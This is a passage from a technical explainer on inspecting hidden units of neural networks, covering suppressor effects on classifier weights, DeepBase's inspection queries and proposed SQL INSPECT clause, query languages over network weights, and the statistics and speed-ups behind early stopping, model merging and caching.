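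Statisticians call a variable like u2 a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model predicts the disease better when it is also given age, so age gets a weight despite having no relationship with the disease.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, found the same problem in brain recordings, where researchers often read a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal is. In one of their constructed examples, a channel with a correlation of 0.83 with the label gets half the weight of a channel with a correlation of 0.04.

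They correct the weights by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the inputs, which gives the covariance between each input and the classifier's output. In the two-unit example, this turns the weights 1 and −1 into 0.25 and 0. The corrected scores show which units carry the pattern, while the raw weights show which units the classifier uses to read it out. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the correction to nonlinear classifiers by applying it to a linear approximation around one input at a time.

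### Why a unit's weight is not a property of the unit

A unit's joint score, unlike its independent score, depends on which other units the user inspects. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* explains that a coefficient describes how the prediction changes with one variable while all the others stay constant. Adding a unit to the group changes which variables are held constant.

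The four-symbol example shows this if least squares replaces logistic regression, whose weights have no finite best value when a classifier can be perfect, because larger weights always reduce the loss. The weight of u1 is 0.2 when it is used alone and 1 when u2 is in the group, while the weight of u2 goes from 0 to −1. If the group also includes a third unit, u3, that equals h, an L1 classifier gives all the weight to u3, because the L1 penalty is smaller for one weight of 1 than for weights of 1 and −1.

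The penalty strength also affects whether a unit looks relevant. If we use only u1 and u2 and add λ · (|w1| + |w2|) to the sum of squared errors, the weight of u2 shrinks as λ grows and reaches 0 at λ = 8/9, above which u2 looks irrelevant again.

Sellam and colleagues point out that a logistic regression on one layer gives its units different coefficients from a regression on the full model. For this reason, their measure l takes a group of units U as input instead of a whole network. A statement such as "unit 86 has a coefficient of 3 for verbs" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the group, the regularization penalty and the penalty's strength.

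A unit's weight also depends on the scale of its activations. If every activation of u2 were twice as large, its weight would be −0.5 instead of −1, although the unit would carry the same information and its correlation would not change. A penalty on large weights makes this problem worse, because a unit with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

The hidden states of an LSTM all lie between −1 and 1, but one unit may use that whole range and another only a small part of it. In one DeepBase benchmark, Sellam and colleagues selected the units with coefficients above 15. A coefficient of 15 can shift the weighted sum by at most 1.5 if the unit's activations run from 0 to 0.1, but by 30 if they run from −1 to 1. The usual fix is to standardise first, subtracting each unit's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Even then, each coefficient still depends on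 which other units are in the group.

Haufe and colleagues tested how well classifier weights show where a signal is, using a simulation in which they knew which channels held it. Simple correlations with the label matched the true map at 0.87. The weights matched it at 0.76 with an L2 penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.44 with no penalty, and they varied more than the correlations between repetitions of the experiment. Even with a penalty, the weights were not a reliable guide to where the signal was.

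In real language networks, the choice of measure changes which units rank highest. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, ranked the units of BERT, a transformer, for each part of speech and compared the top 10 to 50 from each method. The difference of means, which only compares averages, surprisingly shared up to 66% of its units with the elastic net, a trained classifier, and 55% with L1. L2 shared at most 29% with any other method, and Jaccard at most 30% with the difference of means. Random selections overlapped by less than 3%.

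A high group score does not show which ranking is right. Antverg and Belinkov paired each of several unit rankings with two classifiers on multilingual BERT, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In some combinations, one classifier was more accurate with randomly chosen units, or even with the units its ranking put last, than the other was with the units its own ranking put first. When the number of units was small, the linear classifier did better with the units the other method picked than with those its own weights ranked highest.

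## What does an inspection query say?

A unit's score can change with its group, the measure and the text, so a request for scores has to specify all of them. Sellam and colleagues begin with the simplest request: one group of units, one hypothesis function, one measure and one dataset. Developers usually want to compare layers, models or stages of training, so the general problem takes sets of each except the dataset:

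- a dataset D
- a set of unit groups 𝕌, where each group U contains units from a single model
- a set of hypothesis functions H
- a set of measures L

The answer is a set of rows of the form

(u, h, l, s_(u,h,l), s_(U,h,l))

with one row for every unit u in every group U, every hypothesis h in H and every measure l in L. The last two entries are the unit score and the group score that l(U, h, D) returns. The definition has no threshold, so the weakest matches come back along with the strongest.

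If a user inspects the two 500-unit layers of the OpenNMT encoder with 56 hypothesis functions and two measures, the result has 1,000 × 56 × 2 = 112,000 rows. Adding the whole encoder as a third group doubles the number of rows, because each unit then appears twice for every hypothesis and measure, once as a member of its layer and once as a member of the encoder. The definition does not include the group's name, so a practical system needs an extra column to tell the two rows apart.

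### The Python call

DeepBase's working interface is a Python function, inspect(). In simplified form, a request looks like this:

```
scores = [correlation, logistic_regression_L1]
hypotheses = [keyword_rule, ordering_rule, ...]
table = deepbase.inspect([model], dataset, scores, hypotheses)
```

The hypotheses are ordinary Python functions, and DeepBase checks the format of their output as it runs. The result is a Pandas data frame (a Python table) with a value for each combination of model, measure, hypothesis and hidden unit. In the paper's example, the request covers every unit of the SQL-completion model and returns both the correlation of each unit with each grammar rule and the F1 score of a classifier trained on all the units.

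DeepBase can read activations from models built in Keras, a deep-learning library. For other frameworks, the user writes an extractor. It takes a model, some records and a list of unit numbers, and returns an array with one row per symbol and one column per unit. Sellam and colleagues wrote one for the OpenNMT model, which runs on PyTorch.

Users rarely want the whole table. They typically keep the top scores, combine the scores with other statistics, or count the high-scoring units in each layer. These are standard database operations, and the tables can take up several gigabytes even in simple cases, so Sellam and colleagues also propose a way to write inspections in SQL.

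### The INSPECT clause

A SQL query lists the columns to return (SELECT), the tables to read (FROM) and the conditions that rows must meet (WHERE). GROUP BY sorts the remaining rows into groups, and HAVING filters the results after grouping. The proposal adds one more clause:

INSPECT units, hypotheses USING measures OVER sequences

If the user leaves out USING, the measure is correlation. The clause treats networks and hypotheses as rows in database tables, which SQL users call relations:

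| Relation | Each row describes | Columns in the paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| models | a trained network or a snapshot of one | mid (model id), epoch |
| units | a hidden unit | uid (unit id), mid, layer |
| hypotheses | a hypothesis function | h, name |
| inputs | a piece of text | seq |

The database evaluates INSPECT before SELECT. The clause produces a temporary relation with five columns: uid, hid (the hypothesis id), mid, group_score and unit_score. Only later clauses, such as HAVING and SELECT, can use it, so a user cannot filter by score in WHERE. With invented scores for two units, the relation could contain these rows:

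| Measure (not in the relation) | uid | hid | mid | group_score | unit_score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correlation | 12 | keywords | sqlparser | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| correlation | 86 | keywords | sqlparser | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| logistic regression | 12 | keywords | sqlparser | 0.92 | 4.1 |
| logistic regression | 86 | keywords | sqlparser | 0.92 | 0 |

For correlation, the two scores are equal, while logistic regression repeats the group's F1 score in every row. USING accepts several measures, but none of the five columns identifies the measure, so a query with two measures would need a sixth column.

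INSPECT returns a set of rows for each group and then merges the sets into one relation. The usual kinds of user-defined SQL function don't suit inspection. An ordinary function takes the values in one row and returns one value, whereas a classifier has to be fitted to many symbols and units together. An aggregate function, such as an average, reads a whole group of rows but returns a single row, and inspecting a layer of 500 units has to return 500 rows for each hypothesis.

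Correlation can be computed without the new clause. Sellam and colleagues built a comparison system that uses a standard SQL aggregate to correlate stored activations with stored hypothesis values. But a separate program must first extract the activations and load them into the database, which uses a lot of computing resources. The printed query omits the condition that matches activations to hypothesis values by symbol, so running it as written would pair every activation with every hypothesis value and give a correlation of zero.

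### Reading a query line by line

The paper's example finds which units in layer 0 of the SQL model follow SQL keywords at each training epoch (one full pass over the training data).

| Line of the query | What it does |
|---|---|
| `SELECT M.epoch, S.uid` | Returns the epoch and the id of each unit that passes the filters |
| `INSPECT U.uid AND H.h USING corr OVER D.seq AS S` | Correlates each unit with the hypothesis on the text and names the result S |
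| `FROM models M, units U, hypotheses H, inputs D` | Reads the four relations and gives them short names |
| `WHERE M.mid = U.mid AND M.mid = 'sqlparser'` | Matches units to their model and keeps only the SQL model |
| `AND U.layer = 0 AND H.name = 'keywords'` | Keeps the first layer and the keyword hypothesis |
| `GROUP BY M.epoch` | Keeps the snapshots from different epochs separate |
| `HAVING S.unit_score > 0.8` | Drops units with a correlation of 0.8 or less |

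The query returns pairs such as "epoch 4, unit 86" without their scores, which the user could get by adding S.unit_score to the first line. The last line drops units with strong negative correlations; a filter on the absolute value would keep them.

In the example, all the snapshots share the id 'sqlparser', and the query matches units to models by that id alone, so a unit's row does not determine which snapshot's weights to run. A working version would need a separate id for each snapshot.

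The following query is an adaptation, with invented column and measure names, that looks for verb units in a translation encoder:

```
SELECT U.layer, S.uid, S.unit_score, S.group_score
INSPECT U.uid AND H.h USING logreg_l1 OVER D.seq AS S
FROM units U, models M, hypotheses H, inputs D
WHERE U.mid = M.mid AND M.mid = 'en-de'
  AND U.part = 'encoder' AND H.name = 'verb'
GROUP BY U.layer
HAVING S.unit_score <> 0
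```

GROUP BY affects the scores here because it splits the units into two groups of 500, and the database fits one classifier per layer. Without it, a single classifier would use all 1,000 units. The last line keeps only the units that the L1 classifier selects. The 'verb' function has to combine several labels because the Penn Treebank has six tags for different verb forms.

Sellam and colleagues needed three queries to study this encoder: correlation for single units, an L2 classifier on the whole encoder and an L1 classifier on each layer. In SQL, these would differ mainly in their USING and GROUP BY clauses. To compare the trained encoder with an untrained copy, a user would add the copy's id to WHERE and the model id to GROUP BY.

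The INSPECT clause remained a design. An early version of the paper described it in the main text and presented DeepBase as embedded in SQL. A later version moved the clause to an appendix, left a full treatment of database integration out of scope, and presented the Python function as the interface.

### What a model learns as it trains

Sellam and colleagues used a similar query to study how a SQL-completion model changes during training. This model learned a more complex grammar than the one that reached 80% accuracy. Training took 13 epochs, after which performance stopped improving. They inspected three snapshots:

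| Snapshot | Next-character accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 1.1% |
| After epoch 1 | 41% |
| After epoch 4 | 45% |

The hypotheses with the highest F1 scores corresponded to basic SQL clauses, which the model appeared to have learned by the end of the first epoch. The F1 score was higher for the string "ORDER" than for ordering_term, the grammar's name for an ordering expression. The researchers expected the model to need "ORDER" before it could learn ordering_term.

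They concluded that the model learns the clauses, not arbitrary character sequences. The evidence for this is weak. They report only a few of the best-scoring hypotheses, and "ORDER" is a sequence of five characters, which a model of short character sequences could also detect. Since most clauses open with a fixed keyword, units that respond to the keyword could account for much of a clause's score. The analysis does show that the query form lets the user apply the same hypotheses to each snapshot and get comparable scores without writing a new script for each one.

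### Which analyses fit the form?

An inspection query should be able to express any analysis that compares units with labels on the input. Studies that correlate single units with a pattern need an independent measure, and probing studies need a joint one. For example, Sellam and colleagues ran Luigi on C code to repeat Karpathy and colleagues' search for specialised units, and found about a dozen among 128.

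The form also covers images if each pixel counts as a symbol. Network Dissection, a 2017 tool, searches image networks for units that detect objects or textures. It runs the network on images with human-labelled pixels, keeps the regions where a unit is most active, and uses the Jaccard coefficient to measure their overlap with the pixels labelled, for example, "chair". A unit's activation map is coarser than the image, so the tool enlarges the map before measuring the overlap.

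Sellam and colleagues repeated this analysis in DeepBase on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, using more than 10,000 labelled images. The scores correlated strongly with those of the original tool. The researchers attribute the remaining differences to approximate steps, such as estimating quantiles and enlarging the maps, and to a different software environment.

Some annotations lose information when converted to rows. A dependency parse links pairs of words, such as a verb and its subject. For each type of link, Sellam and colleagues marked the words at one end. In a sentence with two verbs and two subjects, the resulting rows show which words are subjects but not which verb each belongs to.

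Other analyses do not fit at all:

- **Attributing an output to the input.** DeepBase accepts any number that a unit produces for each symbol, including the unit's gradient (how much its value changes when the input changes slightly). But finding which source words most affected a translation involves neither a hidden unit nor a hypothesis function.
- **Interventions.** Ablation switches units off and measures the effect on the network's output. An inspection query runs the network unchanged, and its result has no column for such an effect. DeepBase has a separate check, which changes the input text and leaves the network alone.
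- **Open-ended search.** A query tests only the hypotheses that the user supplies. Browsing with LSTMVis can turn up other patterns, and so can methods that generate an artificial input to activate a unit strongly, although a person then has to interpret the result.

### Querying the weights and the function

Database researchers have since developed query languages that treat the network itself as the data. Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, argues that querying a model should go well beyond running it on one input to include questions about its components and its behaviour on all inputs, whereas current platforms for managing models mostly search the models' metadata.

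Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, compare two such languages. The first, FO(**R**), is first-order logic over the real numbers and treats the network as a function F that nobody can look inside. For instance, this formula tests whether the network is stable around an input a:

for all x: if d(x, a) < ε, then |F(x) − F(a)| < δ

where d is a measure of distance. It is true if every input within ε of a gives an output within δ of F(a). That covers infinitely many inputs, while an inspection query covers only the text in its dataset.

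The second language, FO(SUM), treats the network as a graph of units and weighted connections, and can add up values over sets of units. For a network with one input, one hidden layer and one output, this expression computes the output:

b(out) + Σ_x w(x, out) · ReLU(w(in, x) · val + b(x))

Here x ranges over the hidden units, w is a connection's weight, b is the constant that a unit adds to its sum, val is the input value, and ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Because queries in the language can refer to individual units, they can also be used to find hidden units that contribute little to the output on a given input.

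The main theorem covers feedforward networks, which pass values from layer to layer without loops. If such a network uses ReLU and has a known number of layers, FO(SUM) can express every FO(**R**) query that uses only linear arithmetic. If the number of layers is unknown, FO(SUM) can express only trivial queries about the network's function, because it has no way to repeat a step. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*, add recursion to remove this limit. They show that queries in a restricted version of the extended language can be evaluated in polynomial time, but also that some very simple questions about a network's function are NP-complete, even for networks with a single input.

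*SQL4NN* (Gerarts, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2025) stores a network in two tables, one for units and one for connections, and queries them with ordinary SQL. To find units that could be removed, it groups the connections by the unit they lead to and selects the units whose incoming weights are all close to zero. It also reconstructs the shape of the function computed by a network with one input and one hidden layer. A hidden unit computes ReLU(w · x + b), which changes slope at x = −b/w, so a query can calculate every point where the function can bend.

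SQL can also express ablation here. For each hidden unit, the query copies the connections table without that unit's connections, then runs every copy and compares its output with the original network's. Gerarts and colleagues note that this is possible, but they demonstrate the same kind of test on input pixels, by setting them to zero. The full query for a 28 × 28 image took too long to run interactively on a laptop.

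Neither logic has a built-in way to represent linguistic annotations, and FO(**R**) also has no access to the hidden units they would be compared with. SQL4NN comes closest. Its evaluation query already computes the value of every unit, so a user could add a table with one label per input and correlate the labels with the unit values using a standard SQL function. Gerarts and colleagues do not try this, and their demonstrations use small networks that recognise handwritten digits or approximate a sine wave. An LSTM would need further rules for its gates and for carrying its state from word to word. It would also fall outside the theorem of Grohe and colleagues, because its function is not piecewise linear.

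### Searching stored descriptions

With another approach, a user runs the analyses in advance, stores the results and searches them in plain language. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a standard record for each component of a network, which they call a Manifestation Unit. It has up to six fields:

- E: the component's name, such as "Dimension 63"
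- S: the concepts it is associated with, and how strongly
- R: the other components whose activity is related to its own
- D: further statistics
- G: settings for changing its activity
- T: attention patterns, for transformers only

A user might type "which filters encode 'dog'?" The system matches component names exactly and searches most of the other fields by meaning.

Chouman and colleagues tested the records on a face-generating network with 512 dimensions and an image classifier with 224 filters. On average, 89.6% of the top five results were correct for the face generator and 96.8% for the classifier, compared with 18.0% and 20.4% for a keyword search over the same statistics. On GPT-2's 144 attention heads, the S and R fields together worked best, and adding E or D made retrieval worse. The top 30 results included five of the seven heads that earlier research had linked to copying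 names, while a random selection of 30 would include one or two.

The S field is the closest counterpart to an inspection query's result. For the face network, it contains each dimension's correlation with 40 labelled attributes, such as smiling. Correlation is an independent measure, and the attributes are the annotations. The same procedure could fill the field with correlations for parts of speech, although the GPT-2 records describe attention behaviour instead. The annotation must exist when someone builds the records, so a user with a new hypothesis, such as "the second noun in a compound", cannot test it by searching and has to run an inspection first.

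## Why is inspection slow, and how is it made cheap?

Inspection is slow because it compares every unit with every hypothesis function on every symbol of the text. Doubling the text, the units or the hypotheses therefore doubles the work of scoring. DeepBase saves time by sharing work between hypotheses and reading less text.

### What one query costs

Let N be the number of symbols in the dataset, |U| the number of units and |H| the number of hypothesis functions. DeepBase has to run the network, which produces N × |U| activations, and the hypothesis functions, which produce N × |H| values. It then has to compare every column of activations with every column of hypothesis values. For correlation, the total time is roughly

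time ≈ N · (a + b + c · |U| · |H|)

where a is the time to run the network on one symbol, b is the time to run all the hypothesis functions on it, and c is the time for one multiplication during scoring. A logistic regression repeats the scoring part on every pass over the data.

The activations alone take up a lot of space. The C-code model that Sellam and colleagues inspected with Luigi had 128 units and was trained on 6.2 million characters. Its activations over that much text are 794 million numbers, which take up about 3.2 GB at four bytes each (the DeepBase paper gives 3.1 GB), or about 500 times the size of the text.

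The number of comparisons grows even faster. The largest setting in the DeepBase benchmark has 1,024 units and 190 hypothesis functions, or 194,560 pairs. Correlating every pair over the benchmark's default of 890,880 symbols takes 173 billion multiplications.

By this count, running the network can take more work than scoring. An LSTM layer with m units needs about 4m² multiplications per symbol, because its three gates and its candidate content each have an m × m matrix for the previous hidden state. For 512 units, that is about a million. Correlating 512 units with 190 hypotheses takes only about 97,000 per symbol, so running the network should take about ten times as long as scoring. Yet when Sellam and colleagues timed correlation queries, scoring took most of the time. The network ran on a graphics processor (GPU), which does thousands of multiplications at once, while the correlations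 ran on an ordinary processor. The constants a, b and c therefore matter as much as the counts, and they determine which optimisation helps which measure.

### Why a plain database did badly

A database seems suited to tables of several gigabytes. For comparison, Sellam and colleagues built a database version using PostgreSQL and MADLib, an extension that trains statistical models inside the database.

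The simplest layout has one row per value, with columns for the row's id, the unit, the symbol and the activation, but it wastes a lot of space. According to PostgreSQL's *Database Page Layout*, every row has a 23-byte header and a four-byte pointer in its page. If each of the four columns takes four bytes and padding rounds the header up to 24, storing one four-byte activation takes 44 bytes. The activations for the benchmark's default of 512 units and 890,880 symbols would grow from 1.8 GB to about 20 GB. The query would then have to match activations with hypothesis values symbol by symbol, producing 87 billion rows before the database could compute any correlation.

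The alternative is a wide table with one row per symbol and one column per unit. This is compact, but the user has to write a separate expression for each pair, such as the correlation of column "unit 12" with column "hypothesis 7". PostgreSQL allows at most 1,600 columns in a table and 1,664 in a query result. Sellam and colleagues worked with a limit of 1,600 expressions per query, so 194,560 pairs need 122 queries, close to the maximum of 121 scans they report. Each scan reads the whole table. With 1,024 units, the activations take up about 3.6 GB, so 121 scans read about 440 GB.

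Even the wide table barely works at this size, because each row has to fit on an 8 KB page. The 1,024 activations take 4 KB at four bytes each, but they would not fit at eight bytes each.

Logistic regression was also slow. MADLib trains one model per call and scans the tables each time, so 190 hypotheses need at least 190 scans.

### One network for all the classifiers

A simple Python script also repeats work, because it trains a separate logistic regression for each hypothesis and each one shuffles the same activations and copies them to the GPU. DeepBase instead trains all the classifiers as a single network, which it calls model merging. The merged network has one input per hidden unit and one output per hypothesis. With 512 units and 190 hypotheses, it has 97,280 weights and 190 bias terms, and one matrix multiplication gives the predictions for every hypothesis.

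Merging works because the classifiers do not interact. Let w_k be the weights (and constant) for hypothesis k, and L_k(w_k) the loss of its classifier. DeepBase minimises the average

L = (1/|H|) · Σ_k L_k(w_k)

Each set of weights appears in only one term of this sum. Changing the weights for "verb" changes the verb loss and leaves the loss for "noun" as it was, so the weights that minimise the average also minimise each loss separately. The gradients separate in the same way:

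∂L/∂w_k = (1/|H|) · ∂L_k/∂w_k

Sellam and colleagues call this optimisation exact, meaning that it does not change the final scores. That is true of the best possible weights, but training does not always reach them, and a few conditions apply:

- A classifier trained alone can stop as soon as its own score levels off. Keras, the library that DeepBase uses, cannot freeze one output while the others keep learning, so DeepBase loses this option. A merged classifier may therefore end up with slightly different weights and a slightly different F1 score.
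- Averaging divides every gradient by the number of hypotheses. Plain gradient descent with the same step size would learn 190 times more slowly. DeepBase's default training method, Adam, scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so the division hardly matters.
- The penalty on large weights has to be inside each L_k. If a program averaged the prediction losses but added the penalty at full strength, the penalty would be 190 times too strong relative to the loss, and an L1 classifier would select far fewer units.
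- If the classifier has a hidden layer of its own, each hypothesis needs a separate copy of it. DeepBase makes these copies and shares only the inputs. Weights in a shared hidden layer would appear in every L_k, and the losses would no longer separate.

Merging applies only to measures written in Keras. The inspected network can come from any framework.

### Stopping when the scores settle

The other way to save time is to stop reading when further text would hardly change the scores. The user sets an error tolerance, and DeepBase reads the text in blocks of 512 records. After each block, the measure returns its current scores and an estimate of their error, and DeepBase stops when the estimated error is below the tolerance. If a measure cannot estimate its error, DeepBase reads the whole dataset.

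For correlation, the estimate comes from a transformation that the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1915:

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

If r comes from n independent pairs of values, z is approximately normally distributed around its true value, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). A 95% confidence interval for z is therefore z ± 1.96/√(n − 3). Near r = 0, z and r are almost equal, so the interval for r has the same width. The benchmark's tolerance is 0.025, which requires

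1.96/√(n − 3) ≤ 0.025

√(n − 3) ≥ 78.4

n ≥ 6,150

Stronger correlations take fewer symbols to estimate, because a small change in z changes r by only (1 − r²) times as much. About 3,460 symbols are enough at r = 0.5, and about 800 at r = 0.8. Most unit-hypothesis pairs have correlations near 0, so these pairs determine how long a query runs. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of symbols needed.

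One block contains 512 × 30 = 15,360 symbols, more than twice the number the formula requires. If the formula applied, DeepBase could finish a correlation query after one of the benchmark's 58 blocks.

A 95% interval applies to each pair separately, so with 6,150 symbols and 97,280 pairs, the scores of nearly 4,900 pairs would still be off by more than 0.025. A user who keeps only the highest scores will tend to select pairs whose scores were overestimated.

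The formula also assumes that both variables are normally distributed, but a rare label is far from normal. Suppose a construct occurs once in 10,000 symbols, and a unit switches on for half of its occurrences and for nothing else. The true correlation is about 0.71. A block of 15,360 symbols would contain one or two occurrences. If it contains one and the unit responds, the correlation in that block is 1 and Fisher's interval has zero width, so DeepBase could stop with a wrong score. If the unit does not respond, its activation is constant and the correlation is undefined. It would be sensible to also require a minimum number of positive symbols per hypothesis before stopping.

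### Neighbouring symbols are not independent

The figure of 6,150 is for independent symbols, but neighboring symbols in text are correlated. If one character is inside a noun phrase, the next one probably is too, and a unit that tracks the phrase also changes slowly. Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024) point out in *Assessing time series correlation significance* that Fisher's interval is overconfident for such data. The remedy is to replace n with the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision.

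Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) show how large the error can be in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*. They correlated the activity of one region in one person's brain with that of 114 regions in another person's brain. The recordings were unrelated, so about six regions should have passed a 5% significance test by chance. The uncorrected test flagged 40, and three remained after they corrected for dependence between neighbouring time points.

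Among the corrections that Afyouni and colleagues review is a formula published by Maurice Bartlett in 1935. For a unit u and a hypothesis h that are truly uncorrelated, it gives

n_eff = n · (1 − ρ_u ρ_h) / (1 + ρ_u ρ_h)

where ρ_u is the correlation between the unit's activation and its own value one symbol earlier, and ρ_h is the same for the hypothesis. The formula assumes that the dependence fades by a constant factor with each step. If both values are 0.9, as they might be for a phrase that spans many characters, n_eff is about 10% of n. The 6,150 independent symbols then become about 59,000 actual ones, or four blocks instead of one. After a single block, the interval is ± 0.049 instead of the ± 0.016 that the uncorrected formula gives. (The benchmark's records are only 30 symbols long, which limits the dependence and makes the true penalty somewhat smaller.)

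The correction depends on the product of the two values, so it is zero if either value is. Hypotheses that mark a whole span are affected most, and those that mark only the edges of a phrase are affected much less. The same tolerance therefore gives different precision for different hypotheses in one query.

Overlapping windows make this worse because most characters in the SQL data appear in six records, so the 890,880 symbols come from only about 150,000 distinct characters. DeepBase assumes that the records on disk are already shuffled. If they are, an early block contains few copies of the same character, but repeats become more common as a query with a tight tolerance reads more blocks. DeepBase also shuffles the symbols within each block. This helps to train classifiers but adds no information, because the block still contains 30 linked symbols from each record.

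A correction would be cheap to add. Medrano and colleagues estimate the effective sample size from how fast the two signals change from one step to the next:

n_eff ≈ n · √((var(x′) + var(y′)) / 2π)

where x′ and y′ are the step-by-step changes of the two signals, each scaled to a variance of 1. This takes time proportional to n. But the method assumes smooth signals, and a row of 0s and 1s is not smooth. For inspection, it would be simpler to estimate the error from how much the scores vary between records, because different queries are independent of each other even though their symbols are not.

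### When the error estimate is only a plateau

DeepBase has no counterpart to Fisher's formula for logistic regression. It compares the classifier's current validation score with its average over recent batches, which cover 2,048 rows by default, and stops when the difference is below 0.01. This is a common way to decide when to stop training, but it does not bound the error, and it can stop while the score is still rising slowly. With a rare label, the classifier may predict 0 for every symbol during the first batches, which gives an F1 of 0 each time. The difference is then also 0, so DeepBase could stop before the classifier has learned anything. Sellam and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee is available for many measures, which is why they let each measure define its own error.

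Narrower queries can have firmer guarantees. *DeepEverest* (2021) finds the k inputs whose activations in a chosen group of units are closest to those of a given input. As it runs, it keeps a threshold t, and every input it has not yet examined is at least that far away. It can therefore return any examined input within that distance immediately, as a final answer, while it looks for the rest. If the user stops it early, the ratio of t to the distance of the farthest result so far measures the quality of the approximation. For example, if t is 4 and the farthest result is at distance 5, the ratio is 0.8, so any input it has missed is at least 80% as far away as the farthest one on the list. DeepBase can also display scores while it reads, but they are estimates that later blocks may change.

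In *Sampling for Deep Learning Model Diagnosis*, Mehta, Portillo and colleagues (2020) ran queries about activations on samples of 5% to 80% of the data and compared the answers with those for the full dataset. They used two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for galaxies. Random samples gave adequate estimates of the units' average activations but did poorly at identifying the most strongly activated units. This was partly because many queries concerned small subsets, such as the misclassified images of one class, and a random sample often contained none of those images.

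Mehta and colleagues did better by choosing images near the boundaries between classes as well as typical ones. With a 5% sample chosen this way, they recovered 98% of the 100 most activated units for the digits (500 images) but only 70% for the galaxies (105 images). Increasing the galaxy sample to 500 images raised recovery to 85%. They left out queries that compare units with annotations, because their datasets had no annotations. Still, DeepBase users often want the top of a ranking, and rare annotations resemble rare subsets, so the result is a reason to take high scores from a query that stopped early and check them on more text.

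### Extracting only what the query reads

Stopping early saves little time if the system has already run the network over all the text. In the simplest version of early stopping, DeepBase computes and stores all the activations and hypothesis values before scoring them block by block. With streaming extraction, DeepBase reads one block at a time, runs the network and the hypothesis functions on it, updates the scores, and stops once they converge.

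If a query needs only n of the N symbols, the cost changes as follows, where e is the cost of extraction per symbol (a + b in the earlier formula) and s is the cost of scoring:

| Version | Cost |
|---|---|
| No early stopping | N · e + N · s |
| Early stopping, everything extracted first | N · e + n · s |
| Early stopping with streaming | n · e + n · s |

Early stopping alone saves most of the time when s is much larger than e, as with correlation, but it saves very little without streaming when e is larger, as with merged classifiers. With streaming, the running time depends on how quickly the scores settle and hardly at all on dataset size.

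DeepBase keeps extracting values for hypotheses whose results have already settled. Sellam and colleagues found that stopping would save negligible computation, because a merged classifier takes about as much computation for one hypothesis as for all of them, and a single parse of the text supplies the values for every grammar-based hypothesis. DeepBase runs the parser only when a query first needs it and then reuses the parse tree.

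The parser is the slow part. DeepBase's SQL hypotheses use a chart parser from NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, which runs on a single processor core. But a developer who inspects a model repeatedly during training usually keeps the same hypotheses and the same text, so their values do not change. DeepBase can keep these values in memory and discard the least recently used ones when space runs out. Only the activations have to be computed again for each new version of the model. (Whether to store activations too is a separate question, since they are much larger and change with every version.)

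The GPU runs the inspected network and trains the merged classifiers. Correlation is computed on the CPU, so model merging does not apply to it. Sellam and colleagues found that training the classifiers on the GPU helped only when the inspected model had many hidden units.

### The benchmark

Sellam and colleagues measured these effects on networks that complete SQL queries. They generated the queries from a simplified SQL grammar with 95 to 171 rules and trained each network to predict the next character after a window of 30. The networks' accuracy averaged 49.7%. By default, they used 29,696 records of 30 symbols, 512 hidden units and 142 grammar rules, and they varied the numbers of records, units and hypotheses. They ran the tests on virtual machines with 32 GB of memory, eight virtual processors and an Nvidia Tesla K80 GPU, and averaged each time over three runs.

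The effect of each optimisation depended strongly on the measure:

| Optimisation | Correlation | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Model merging | Does not apply | Considerable gain |
| Early stopping alone | Largest gain | No gain |
| Streaming extraction | Further, smaller gain | 6 times faster on average, up to 11 |
| Caching hypothesis values | 1.9 times faster on average | 12.4 times faster on average, up to 19.5 |

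The results match the runtime formulas. For correlation, streaming helped more as the number of records grew and less as the number of units grew, because scoring again took up most of the time when there were many units. Relaxing the tolerance made correlation faster but had much less effect on logistic regression, whose scores converge slowly.

Caching the hypothesis functions' values in memory made logistic regression queries 12.4 times faster, reducing them to about 20 seconds. The hypothesis functions had therefore taken about 92% of the query time. After all the other optimisations, the main bottleneck for these queries was thus an ordinary parser, not the neural network or the statistics. By the same calculation, the hypothesis functions had taken about 47% of the time for correlation queries.

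In the body of the paper, DeepBase is 72 times faster than a standard Python implementation on average and up to 96 times faster. The abstract understates the maximum, giving the speed-up as "up to 72x". Compared with the database version, DeepBase was 200 times faster on average and up to 419 times faster, though the maximum reported for the caching experiment is 413. The slowest DeepBase run took 10.3 minutes.

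The researchers ran the baselines to completion only at the smallest setting of each experiment and stopped larger runs after 30 minutes. A stopped run gives only a lower bound on the baseline's time, so the real ratios at larger sizes could be higher. The very high ratios probably come from runs without a time limit, because a 30-minute baseline would be 419 times slower than DeepBase only if DeepBase finished in about four seconds.

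### What the baselines and the data leave untested

A speed-up also depends on how good the slower program is. For correlation, there is a well-known way to avoid separate calculations for each pair. If the program first shifts and scales every column so that its values add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1, the correlation of two columns is the sum of their products. All the correlations then come from a single matrix multiplication,

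R = Xᵀ Y

where X holds the standardised activations, with one column per unit, and Y holds the hypothesis values. The result has one row per unit and one column per hypothesis.

Geneticists use this method to compare thousands of traits with thousands of genetic markers. Matrix eQTL, which *ulfasQTL* applies to gene-splicing data, computes its correlations this way. In *Speeding up eQTL scans in the BXD population using GPUs*, a scan of about 36,000 traits in mouse spleens took 0.06 seconds, and one of 1.2 million traits took 2.82 seconds. Those scans use far fewer observations per pair than DeepBase does, so their times are not directly comparable. The GPU also helped most with nearly square matrices, whereas activation tables are very tall and narrow.

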